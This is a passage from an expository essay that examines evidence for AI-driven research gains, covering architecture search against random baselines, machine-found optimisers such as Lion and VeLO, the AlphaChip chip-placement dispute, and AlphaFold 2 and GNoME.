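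Their comparison with DARTS is more solid. DARTS was published with a lead over random search of 3.7 points of perplexity on text and 0.53 points of error on images. Once random search had a proper budget, the lead fell to 0.7 and 0.27. DARTS still won, but most of its advantage on text and half of its advantage on images had come from giving random search too small a budget. Simple random baselines later did well against some programs that search for code, too.

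Li and Talwalkar then combined random choice with weight sharing and scored 55.5 on text, better than DARTS. When they repeated the whole search with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), they scored 56.5. This one-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than the gap between the published scores of ENAS and DARTS. They also checked 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences since 2018, and none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

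Their figures also show that better training of an old design improved results on text more than Zoph and Le's search for a new one. Other researchers soon trained a network built from the LSTM, a recurrent cell that two people designed in 1997, with better safeguards against memorising the text. The network reached a perplexity of 57.3, five points better than the machine-designed cell's 62.4, and was less than half the size.

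### The search, the scorer and the recipe

A program can fail to beat random choice because every network in the search space is good, or because it can't find the good ones. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations. They ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO, ten times each, and trained the network that each run chose. Their baseline was a single network drawn at random from the same space, also repeated ten times. This baseline is easier to beat than random search, which draws several networks and keeps the best.

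On the text task, the random networks averaged a perplexity of 60.1, and the three methods averaged 59.9, 60.6 and 62.0. On the image task, all three methods beat the random networks, but by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues described the methods as similar to random choice overall. That is slightly too strong for images, because their own statistics show that the small leads of ENAS and NAO are unlikely to be due to luck.

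They then moved to search spaces where they could know how well every network performed. One had only 32 recurrent cells, so they trained them all. Another was NASBench-101, a public table of 423,624 image networks that its makers had already trained and scored. The best network in that table was 95.1 percent accurate, but the three methods missed it and found none better than 93.3 percent.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to weight sharing. They ranked the networks by their scores with shared weights and again by their scores after separate training, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 for the largest set of image networks, so the shared-weight scores were a poor guide to how good a network was. When Yu and colleagues used the scores from separate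 training instead, ENAS's chance of beating random choice on the same search budget rose from 7 to 90 percent, and NAO's rose from 62 to 92 percent. The search strategies could work, but weight sharing, which made them practical to run, had undermined them. Better scores also help random search. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) found it competitive with elaborate methods when the shared network was properly trained.

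Even a fair win over random choice leaves open how much of a network's accuracy comes from its architecture. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods on five sets of images. For each method and dataset, they trained eight networks that the method found and eight random ones from the same search space, with the same recipe, and computed

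relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of found networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks

The results ranged from −3.4 to +2.9 percent. The networks found were worse in 13 of the 40 combinations, and only one method, PDARTS, did better on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, which everyone used to develop their methods, the largest gain was 0.69 percentage points.

Next, Yang and colleagues held the architectures fixed and changed the training recipe. They took eight random networks from DARTS's search space and added tricks from recent papers, such as blanking out part of each training image, training for longer and making the layers wider. Accuracy was more than 3 percentage points higher with the fullest recipe than with the plainest. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight networks was 98.15 percent accurate, a quarter of a point below the best published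 result.

The researchers also trained 214 random networks from the same space, and their accuracy ranged from 96.2 to 97.6 percent. When the researchers deliberately gave the program a poor set of operations to choose from, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the networks' quality came from the overall plan, which people had fixed before the program filled in its choices. BACON had similar help when it was given the two columns of data that mattered. In both cases, the final score didn't show how much work people had done.

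### The best result to expect from n tries

Changing only the random seed changed the score of one of Yang and colleagues' networks by as much as 0.39 points, more than many published gains. Researchers could therefore report an apparent gain by running several seeds and picking the best result. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) introduced a formula to correct for this. It gives the best score to expect from a method after n tries, using only the scores the researcher already has.

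Take a method's scores from past trials, each with randomly chosen settings, and let P(V ≤ v) be the share of them that are no higher than v. The derivation has three steps:

1. The best of n tries is no higher than v only if every one of the n tries is no higher than v. The tries are independent, so the probability of this is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.
2. By the same reasoning, the probability that the best is strictly below v is P(V < v)ⁿ. Subtracting the two gives the probability that the best is exactly v.
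3. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best:

E(best of n) = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

Suppose five trials of an old method scored 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94. For n = 5, the calculation looks like this:

| Score v | P(V ≤ v) | P(V ≤ v)⁵ | Probability that v is the best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 91 | 0.4 | 0.0102 | 0.0099 |
| 92 | 0.6 | 0.0778 | 0.0675 |
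| 93 | 0.8 | 0.3277 | 0.2499 |
| 94 | 1.0 | 1.0000 | 0.6723 |

Multiplying each number in the first column by the number in the last column and adding the results gives about 93.6, the expected best score from five tries. For a single try the formula gives the plain average, 92, and for two and three tries it gives 92.8 and 93.2. Suppose the inventor of a new method tries it five times and reports a best score of 93.5. The old method would be expected to reach 93.6 with five tries, so the reported score is no evidence that the new method is better, even though it is 1.5 points above the old method's average.

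Dodge and colleagues found that the winner of a comparison can depend on how many tuning attempts each method gets. In one test on film reviews, a simple statistical classifier did better with fewer than ten attempts and a neural network did better with more, so an accurate paper could have favoured either method.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula's estimate is too low on average. The formula treats the n tries as draws that can repeat, so it includes cases in which the researcher draws the 92 twice and never draws the 94. The paper's corrected version removes this bias by never drawing a trial twice. It gives 94 for the example instead of 93.6, which makes the new method's 93.5 look slightly worse. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021)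 tested three such estimates and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better than the unbiased one did, apparently because they vary less from sample to sample.

Both versions assume independent random tries, but many researchers look at each result before choosing the next settings, which breaks this assumption. Neither version can predict the results of a bigger budget than the recorded one.

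### Optimisers found and learned by machine

Researchers also used automated search to design optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights. The gradient, computed on each batch of training examples, shows how a small change in each weight would change the error. The standard optimiser for language models has long been AdamW, which is unrelated to the yeast robot Adam. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. Developers spend most of their training budget on runs that use an optimiser, so a better one would save money on nearly every model.

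In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues, mostly from Google, used evolution to search for an optimiser. They started with a thousand copies of AdamW, written as a short program. At each step, their software picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and added, deleted or altered a line in the copy. It then discarded the oldest program. The lines could use 45 mathematical functions. The software scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. The whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days.

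Random search failed badly at finding optimisers. Chen and colleagues scored over two million random programs, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. Their evolutionary search beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even when each had four times as much computing. Random search is hard to beat only where people have already removed the bad options, as they had in DARTS's architecture search space, where nearly every network works. Nearly every random string of mathematical operations, by contrast, is useless as an optimiser.

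The scorer could mislead this search too. Candidates often kept improving on the small models after they had begun to get worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues passed the best ones through a series of bigger tests, 10 and then 100 times the size. People did the last stage. The surviving program contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other clutter, and the team removed whatever made no difference. What remained they named Lion:

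step = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past ones. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down, apart from a separate term that shrinks all the weights slightly. Lion saves memory by storing one running average per weight, where AdamW stores two. Human researchers had used the sign of the gradient since at least 1993, but Lion's way of combining it with the averages was new.

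Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the computing needed for training by a factor of up to five for some image classifiers, 2.3 for some image generators and up to two for some small language models. They also reported that when they trained language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters (weights) on a much larger collection of text, the models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the standard optimiser, although they did somewhat better on test questions.

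*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) offers some support for the sign rule, because it describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates. But Lion was already well known, so the people who set up that search had a reason to make such updates available to it. They also scored candidates on runs of only 500 training steps, a tiny fraction of a real training run.

In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google introduced VeLO, an optimiser that is a neural network rather than a formula. It takes gradients as input and outputs changes to the model's weights. They trained it on thousands of small training jobs using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing, roughly forty times as much as the search for Lion used, ignoring differences between chip generations. They said it needed no tuning and usually beat well-tuned rivals, but warned that it struggled with models and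 training runs much larger than those it had learned from.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, by Fady Rezk and colleagues (2023), tested VeLO on an independent set of benchmark tasks. It found that people did need to tune one of VeLO's settings for each problem, and that VeLO reduced the training error no faster than competing optimisers. This is a worse outcome than Lion's, because the claim that failed to replicate, VeLO's generality, was the main one its inventors had made.

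### Retuning the competition

By 2025, people had published many optimisers with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, yet almost every big developer still used AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, compared AdamW with ten rivals on language models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Lion was the only machine-found optimiser among them, so the study tests how people measure such gains more than machine discovery itself.

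The Stanford group's comparison differed from earlier ones mainly in how it tuned each optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. The group varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly helped, and repeated the process until no change clearly helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest models, where a full search would have taken too much compute.

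They measured speedups by fitting a curve to AdamW's results, which gives AdamW's error for any amount of training text. If a rival reaches a given error with 10 billion words and AdamW would need 14 billion according to the curve, the speedup is 1.4.

Much of the published progress disappeared in tests by Wen, Hall and colleagues. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model of 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a rival no better than AdamW could have appeared up to twice as fast. Giving all the optimisers the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because each works best with its own. The setting that controls how fast weights shrink is best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, so a comparison at 0.1 would be unfair to Lion. The inventors of the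 optimiser Soap were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what the tests found.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, measured by the training text needed. The best rivals, Soap and Muon, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the models trained with the rivals also scored no better on a set of standard tests. Lion was close to AdamW, at most 5 percent slower and sometimes faster, but its relative speed fell as the models grew. Chen and colleagues, however, had seen Lion's speedup increase with size in their own experiments with small language models.

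Model size matters for any claim about faster AI research, because researchers have to test most ideas on small models. A laboratory, or an AI agent working for one, could find many real improvements at 100 million parameters, but few of them might still help much in the final model, which may be thousands of times larger.

The largest model in the Stanford study was small by commercial standards, and the prediction that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters is an extrapolation. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon anyway. Another group ran a similar comparison at the same time with smaller batches of text and ranked some of the optimisers differently. Lion's biggest claimed savings were on images, which the Stanford group didn't test, and its saving in memory doesn't depend on any of these comparisons.

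### What lasted

Some machine-found designs have done well outside the papers that introduced them. Chen and colleagues reported that Google was using Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Architecture search has been most useful on phones, where a network must be both fast and accurate and the best compromise depends on the chip. Google's MobileNetV3 (2019), a widely used family of small image networks, came from an automated search followed by manual changes.

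Among the most durable finds are formulas short enough to fit on one line. In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google evolved a language model architecture they named Primer, and reported that it cut the cost of training by up to four times at 500 million parameters. When they took the evolved program apart, they found that two changes accounted for most of the gain. One of these replaced a standard function in the network, the ReLU, with its square:

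ReLU(x) = max(0, x), squared ReLU(x) = max(0, x)²

The squared ReLU has since appeared in large models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, and in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An earlier Google search, in 2017, produced Swish, a function now used in many leading language models and in the networks that Wen, Hall and colleagues used for their optimiser tests. Human researchers had proposed the same function a year before, but the search helped to make it popular. Because a one-line formula is easy for other people to try in their own networks, both functions have been tested independently many times, and they have held up.

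Architecture search has also beaten random search in some fair comparisons. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), by a different team mostly at Google, used the NASBench-101 table, which gives a true score for every network, so weight sharing can't interfere. After 2,000 networks, random search had found one with an average accuracy of 93.66 percent, and evolutionary search had found one with 93.97. A search that could see the validation score of every network in the table would average 94.18, so evolution had closed more than half of the gap between random search and that score. A simpler method did better. It trained 172 random networks, fitted a model to predict accuracy from architecture, and then trained only the networks with the best predictions. It reached the accuracy that evolution had after 5,000 networks about 23 times faster. *Can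 weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues) compared weight-sharing searches, which need less compute, with random search on larger image tasks. The gains depended on the task and were substantial on some realistic ones.

They also argue that if almost any network from DARTS's search space is 97 percent accurate, then somebody has worked out what good networks have in common, and anyone who needs a network can draw one at random and save weeks of work. Yu and colleagues similarly warned that a tie with random choice doesn't mean a method performs poorly. This is a good reply to the charge that the field achieved nothing, but a weaker one to the question of what the machines contributed, because people built the search spaces.

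Even so, earlier searches helped people design the later, better search spaces, though nobody has measured how much. In 2018, for example, a team that included Google researchers cut the set of operations for a new search from 13 to 8 by dropping those that an earlier Google search had never used in its best networks.

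## The dispute over AI chip placement, 2020 to 2025

Google designs its own AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs) on which the searches for Lion and VeLO ran. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), a Google team described a program that does part of this design work. Better chips give AI researchers more computing power for the same money, so a program that improves chips or speeds up their design is a case of AI helping to build AI. The team made this point in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), the *Nature* article that made the program famous.

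Outsiders could rerun most architecture searches because the datasets were public, but the main evidence for Google's chip placement program came from confidential TPU designs. Researchers have argued for years over whether the program beats simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s.

### Placing the parts of a chip

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing unit. A block can contain a few hundred macros (large components, mostly memories) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). A good placement of the macros keeps the wires short, leaves room for them and lets signals arrive on time. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, human designers spent months placing macros, waiting up to 72 hours for commercial design software to evaluate each attempt.

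Google's program, which the company named AlphaChip in 2024, learns from scores, much as Zoph and Le's controller did. It works like this:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, on average about 30 squares each way.
2. A neural network takes the macros one at a time, largest first, and chooses a permitted square for each.
3. After the last macro, a simpler method places the clusters by treating the wires as springs.
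4. The program scores the layout and adjusts the network accordingly.

The score is the negative of a proxy cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the components are, and λ and γ set how much each counts. The proxy cost stands in for what designers care about, such as power and speed, because the network needs tens of thousands of scored layouts and commercial software is far too slow to supply them.

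AlphaChip is pre-trained on other blocks before it places a new one. Its developers consider this the method's main advantage, because simulated annealing starts from scratch on every block.

### The claims of 2021

The *Nature* article said that in under six hours the program produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". It added that Google had already used the layouts in a forthcoming TPU.

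The article compared AlphaChip's layouts with human ones on five TPU blocks. On all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout. But the total time by which signals missed their deadlines was larger in AlphaChip's layout on three of the five, including one where it was 170 nanoseconds, against 98 for the human layout. The article's claim is reasonable for most of its measures, but "comparable" is generous for total timing.

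Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, a placement program from the University of California, San Diego, and with simulated annealing. Annealing starts from any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost with probability

exp(−increase in cost / t)

where t, the temperature, falls during the run. At a temperature of 0.005, the program accepts a cost increase of 0.01 about 14 percent of the time. At 0.001 it does so about once in 22,000 tries. It can therefore climb out of a mediocre layout early on, and later it only refines what it has. In Google's test, annealing's wires were 14.4 percent longer than AlphaChip's on average and its congestion was 24.1 percent higher.

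### Two groups strengthen the baseline

A second team at Google, with outside co-authors, thought the annealing in that test was weak. They added two kinds of move to it, and gave it better starting layouts and the same computing time as AlphaChip. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, reports in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) that the improved annealing usually found better layouts than AlphaChip, and did so faster.

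Google declined to publish the second team's paper. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), three of AlphaChip's makers write that an internal committee judged that the paper's experiments didn't support its conclusions. They also say they got much better results from AlphaChip on the same task and beat the improved annealing. They add that Markov was an author of the second team's paper, which his article doesn't disclose, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome, and part of the data is secret, so this test does little to settle the dispute.

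*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) is far easier to check. Cheng and Kahng also have an interest, since they had helped to write RePlAce. The San Diego group started from Google's released code, worked out how its hidden parts behaved, and wrote their own annealing program. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on four of six modern test cases and on all 17 older ones. It also produced shorter wires on five of the six modern cases, while AlphaChip had better total timing on four. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs. On one of these, a processor called BlackParrot, a commercial tool from Cadence used 37 percent less wire than AlphaChip in one version and 41 percent less in another.

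Cheng and colleagues also found that the released code differed from the article. For example, the article set λ and γ to 0.01, while the code used 0.5 and 1. More seriously, the code needed a starting position for every component, which it used to group the cells into clusters. Google's team had taken these positions from commercial software but didn't mention this in the article. When the San Diego group tested the effect, AlphaChip's wires were 7 to 10 percent shorter with sensible starting positions than with meaningless ones, such as every component piled in a corner.

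Markov saw this as one of several signs that the article couldn't support its claims. He also objected that Google had run RePlAce on clustered circuits, which it wasn't meant for, that the article didn't include the human designers' qualifications, and that the "six hours" excluded pre-training.

### The reply, and a second test

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not tested their method. They said the group had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also said it had stopped training too early and used less computing power, with 26 processes to collect experience where Google used 512, and 8 graphics processors where Google used 16. Finally, they objected that the group had used chip technologies of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's designs were at 7 or below, where wiring problems are different.

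The San Diego group then repeated the work with these objections in mind. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | 2023 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | none | Google's own pre-trained network |
| Processes collecting experience | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | 200 | 400 |
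| Chip technology, nanometres | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |
| Annealing has lower proxy cost | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| Annealing has shorter wires | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| AlphaChip has better total timing | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 |

The objection about pre-training was the most important. The group had a fair reason not to pre-train in 2023, because Google had said in its instructions that training from scratch gave results as good as the article's or better, and it released no pre-trained network until 2024. But this left AlphaChip's main advantage untested. When the group did test pre-training, it helped, cutting the proxy cost on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot from 1.057 to 0.970. It also worked on a very large design on which training from scratch had failed. Annealing still did better on both, with a cost of 0.878 on BlackParrot.

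On computing power, Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Google researchers, which recommended the eight-processor set-up that Cheng's team used and indicated that more data-collecting processes speed up training without improving the result. On Ariane, a small processor that is Google's only public test case, Cheng's team got a slightly lower proxy cost from AlphaChip than Google had published, which is good evidence that they were running it properly. Stopping training too early doesn't explain their results either, since they doubled the training and restarted failed runs.

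The group has only partly answered the objection about unrepresentative chips. One of the 7-nanometre technologies is an academic model that no factory uses. The other is Google's version of Ariane, whose public files lack the data needed to check timing. Nobody outside Google can run a TPU block. The group's own summary lists "None" as the remaining gap for every objection, which is too generous.

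Six wins out of nine is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fair coin gives six or more heads in nine tosses about a quarter of the time. The sizes of the wins are more informative. Annealing's proxy cost was 9 to 17 percent lower on the three versions of BlackParrot, whereas repeated runs on a smaller design varied by only about 1 percent. AlphaChip won every time on MemPool, which has the most macros of the three designs. Its lead in timing is less certain, since neither method optimizes for timing and the timing total varies greatly from run to run.

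The critics' finding that starting positions affected AlphaChip's results did not hold up. They had tested this in 2023 on a 45-nanometre version of Ariane. In the 2025 test, which used a 7-nanometre version and newer code, AlphaChip did just as well with meaningless starting positions as with sensible ones. Goldie and colleagues had reported the same for a TPU block. The original article should have mentioned the step that supplies these positions, but that step probably doesn't explain AlphaChip's results.

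Goldie and colleagues also thought it unfair to compare a method from 2020 with commercial software released later. The San Diego group therefore ran Cadence's 2019 version on one design. The resulting layout had wires 13 percent shorter than AlphaChip's but worse total timing. Human experts beat AlphaChip on five of the six versions of the two larger designs, and none of their layouts took more than 12 hours. Google's months of human work may have included rounds of changes to the circuit itself, so the two times aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast between "hours" and "months" is less impressive than it was in 2021.

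The two sides disagree about how well the proxy cost predicts the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues consider it a poor guide because, among AlphaChip's better layouts for one design, the rank agreement (Kendall's tau) between proxy cost and the final measurements was only 0.05 to 0.40. Goldie and colleagues had already rejected a similar finding from the 2023 test. They objected that it covered only layouts with a low proxy cost, and that the agreement was weak but positive for every measurement except area. They also pointed to another placement program, whose developers found that similar costs do track the final measurements. If Cheng and colleagues are right, annealing's wins on proxy cost are also weaker evidence that it produces better chips.

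The claim that AlphaChip beats well-run annealing has failed on public designs, and the claim that it matches human experts has failed on most of the larger ones. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but lists its slow learning as a weakness and uses human experts' layouts as guidance.

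### What belongs in the budget

Google's team and its critics both say they compared the methods fairly, partly because they count different things. In an invented example, a company's learned placer needs 8,000 hours of computing for pre-training, 2,000 for tuning its settings and 500 for each block. Annealing needs no pre-training but takes 1,000 hours for tuning and 1,500 for each block.

| What the budget includes | Learned placer, hours per block | Annealing, hours per block |
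|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 500 | 1,500 |
| Final run and tuning, over 4 blocks | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| Final run, tuning and pre-training, over 4 blocks | 3,000 | 1,750 |
| Final run, tuning and pre-training, over 40 blocks | 750 | 1,525 |

Each row is the right one for some users. The first applies to an engineer who already has the trained network, and the third to a company that will place only four blocks. If the inventor matches budgets by the first row and a critic by the third, each will accuse the other of giving the better method too small a budget.

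The *Nature* article left out pre-training when it compared computing time. It gave AlphaChip 1,920 processor-hours per block and annealing 2,880, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, and concluded that annealing had more. Pre-training used 20 machines of the same kind for 48 hours, or 19,200 processor-hours. Spread over the five test blocks, that brings AlphaChip's total to 5,760 per block, twice as much as annealing had. The totals are equal only if one round of pre-training serves 20 blocks. Google used 25 AlphaChip layouts in a single TPU, so leaving out pre-training may be nearly right for Google but quite wrong for a smaller company.

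The San Diego group also reported only final runs. For the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip took 21,507 processor-hours and annealing took 896. Adding Google's pre-training would widen this gap.

Tuning is harder to measure because people do much of it. In 2021, annealing's budget covered 16 combinations of settings, but little work went into its possible moves and starting layouts. By 2025, annealing had the tuning advantage. The San Diego group had spent years improving its annealing program and had added a step that periodically copies the best layouts over the worst, while it ran AlphaChip at Google's default settings with one change that Google's engineers suggested. A newly improved old method can beat a new method at default settings for the same reason that a tuned AdamW caught up with its rivals.

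Training data can't be measured in processor-hours. Google trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks that it already had and that nobody else can buy. Markov suspects contamination, because the training blocks may have closely resembled the test blocks. Goldie and colleagues deny it, and outsiders can't check because the designs are secret. Even if Markov is right, the resemblance would do no harm inside Google, where engineers revise similar blocks for each new chip. It would undermine only the broader claim that the program can place chips of a kind it wasn't trained on.

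### *Nature*'s inquiry and the chips in use

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the article, warning readers that people had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The accompanying commentary in *Nature* was withdrawn by its author. In April 2024, according to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote to them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the article's authors. The same month, Google DeepMind announced the release of the pre-trained network in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

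The outcome counts against the most serious accusations. Markov had repeated allegations of fraud from a lawsuit by a researcher Google had dismissed. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that this researcher admitted having no evidence of fraud. But researchers can report their experiments honestly and still compare their method with a weak baseline. *Nature*'s decision doesn't settle which method is better. Markov also complained that the addendum's new results came from just one more secret TPU block.

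Google's best evidence is that it kept using AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the Trillium chip and 7 in Axion, a processor for data centres. They say the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the layouts, and that Google would not risk a multibillion-dollar project to make a research paper look good. They also describe a test from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where each came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties, and it came first more often than the human experts did. The tool vendors' licences forbid publishing the details.

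Markov suggests that Google may simply have been using its own product, perhaps on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed. This could explain a few layouts, but it is a weaker explanation for growing use over three generations of TPU. Unlike most benchmark tests, the engineers' choice involved real alternatives and high stakes. It is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts were fit to manufacture and at least competitive with what the engineers would otherwise have used, but poor evidence that AlphaChip beats the improved annealing, because nobody has reported that the engineers were offered it. The magazine Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results that would show AlphaChip's performance, but didn't get them.

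Use in production is even weaker evidence that the method speeds up chip development. The 2021 article predicted that the method would save thousands of hours of human effort on each new generation of chips, but a count of layouts doesn't measure hours saved. Even if the method did save those hours, the next TPU would arrive sooner only if placement had been delaying it.

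## AI predictions in biology and materials science, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in a contest where other people chose the problems and withheld the answers. At the time, the chip team at its sister company Google was testing its own program on designs that outsiders couldn't see. AlphaFold 2's results have held up better than almost any other discovery claim by an AI company. Materials science had no comparable contest when similar claims appeared there in 2023, and chemists spent years arguing about what the programs had found.

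### AlphaFold 2 and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well programs can predict the shape from the order alone.

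Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not released. They send the amino acid sequences to the competing groups, which have three weeks to return their predictions. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers choose proteins that are harder to predict than average, including some with no detectable relative among the known structures.

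The main score, GDT_TS, compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its measured position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as an average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If 70 percent are within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2, 98 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 89.5.

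In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures about as accurately as experiments determine them, with a median score of 92.4. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest proteins, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

CASP's rules prevented cherry-picking, because DeepMind had no say in which proteins it would face and the organisers published every group's results. A group could submit up to five predictions for each protein, but the main ranking used the one it had marked as its first choice. The rules also kept the answers out of the training data, since the measured shapes weren't public when DeepMind trained the program. The data did include relatives of many of the proteins, but DeepMind's rivals could learn from the same public database. Those rivals were also a good baseline because they ran their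 own methods and wanted to win. AlphaChip, by contrast, was compared with simulated annealing run by the team that built AlphaChip.

That left the possibility of a leak. During the contest, one assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that group 427, DeepMind's anonymous entry, was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". One of the targets provided evidence against a leak. Andrei Lupas's group in Germany had X-ray data on a receptor protein that spans a microbe's cell membrane, but in about ten years had not managed to work out its shape. Since nobody knew the shape, nobody could have leaked it to DeepMind. Lupas's group solved it within hours by starting from DeepMind's prediction.

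Some of the predictions were accurate enough to check experimental results. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three CASP proteins for which nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data existed. AlphaFold 2's predictions fitted the data at least as well as the experimenters' own structures for two of the proteins, and less well for the third, which moves a lot. In one case, the experimenters used the prediction to find a better structure.

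The CASP contest doesn't equalise computing budgets, and DeepMind had far more computing power than most university groups. The results showed that AlphaFold 2's predictions were accurate, but they didn't show that its method was the most efficient. DeepMind published the code in 2021, and an academic group later rebuilt the program as OpenFold, trained it from scratch and got about the same accuracy.

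It is unclear whether AlphaFold 2 has sped up biology. In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, reported that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures than comparable researchers who didn't. But the busiest laboratories may have adopted the program first, which could account for some of the difference. The Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit measured structures, released roughly 14,000 of them in 2020 and only slightly more in 2023. Biology could still have sped up, because biologists who trust a prediction may skip measuring the structure and spend the time on other work. King (2026) reports in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that more than 200 million predicted structures are now available. King, who built the robots Adam and Eve, also points out that a program of this kind does only one part of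 a scientist's work. People chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success.

### GNoME and the meaning of "stable"

In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *Nature* that their program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they listed as stable. They called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

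GNoME worked in a loop:

1. Software proposed crystals, either by swapping elements in known ones or by trying random arrangements of the atoms in a chemical formula.
2. A neural network estimated the energy of each proposal and discarded the unpromising ones.
3. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, density functional theory (DFT), computed the energy of the rest more accurately.
4. The results went into the network's training data, and the loop began again.

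By the end, density functional theory (DFT) calculations confirmed more than 80 percent of the structures that the network picked, up from less than 6 percent at the start. But DFT is also a computational method, so at this stage the network had learned to predict the output of another program.

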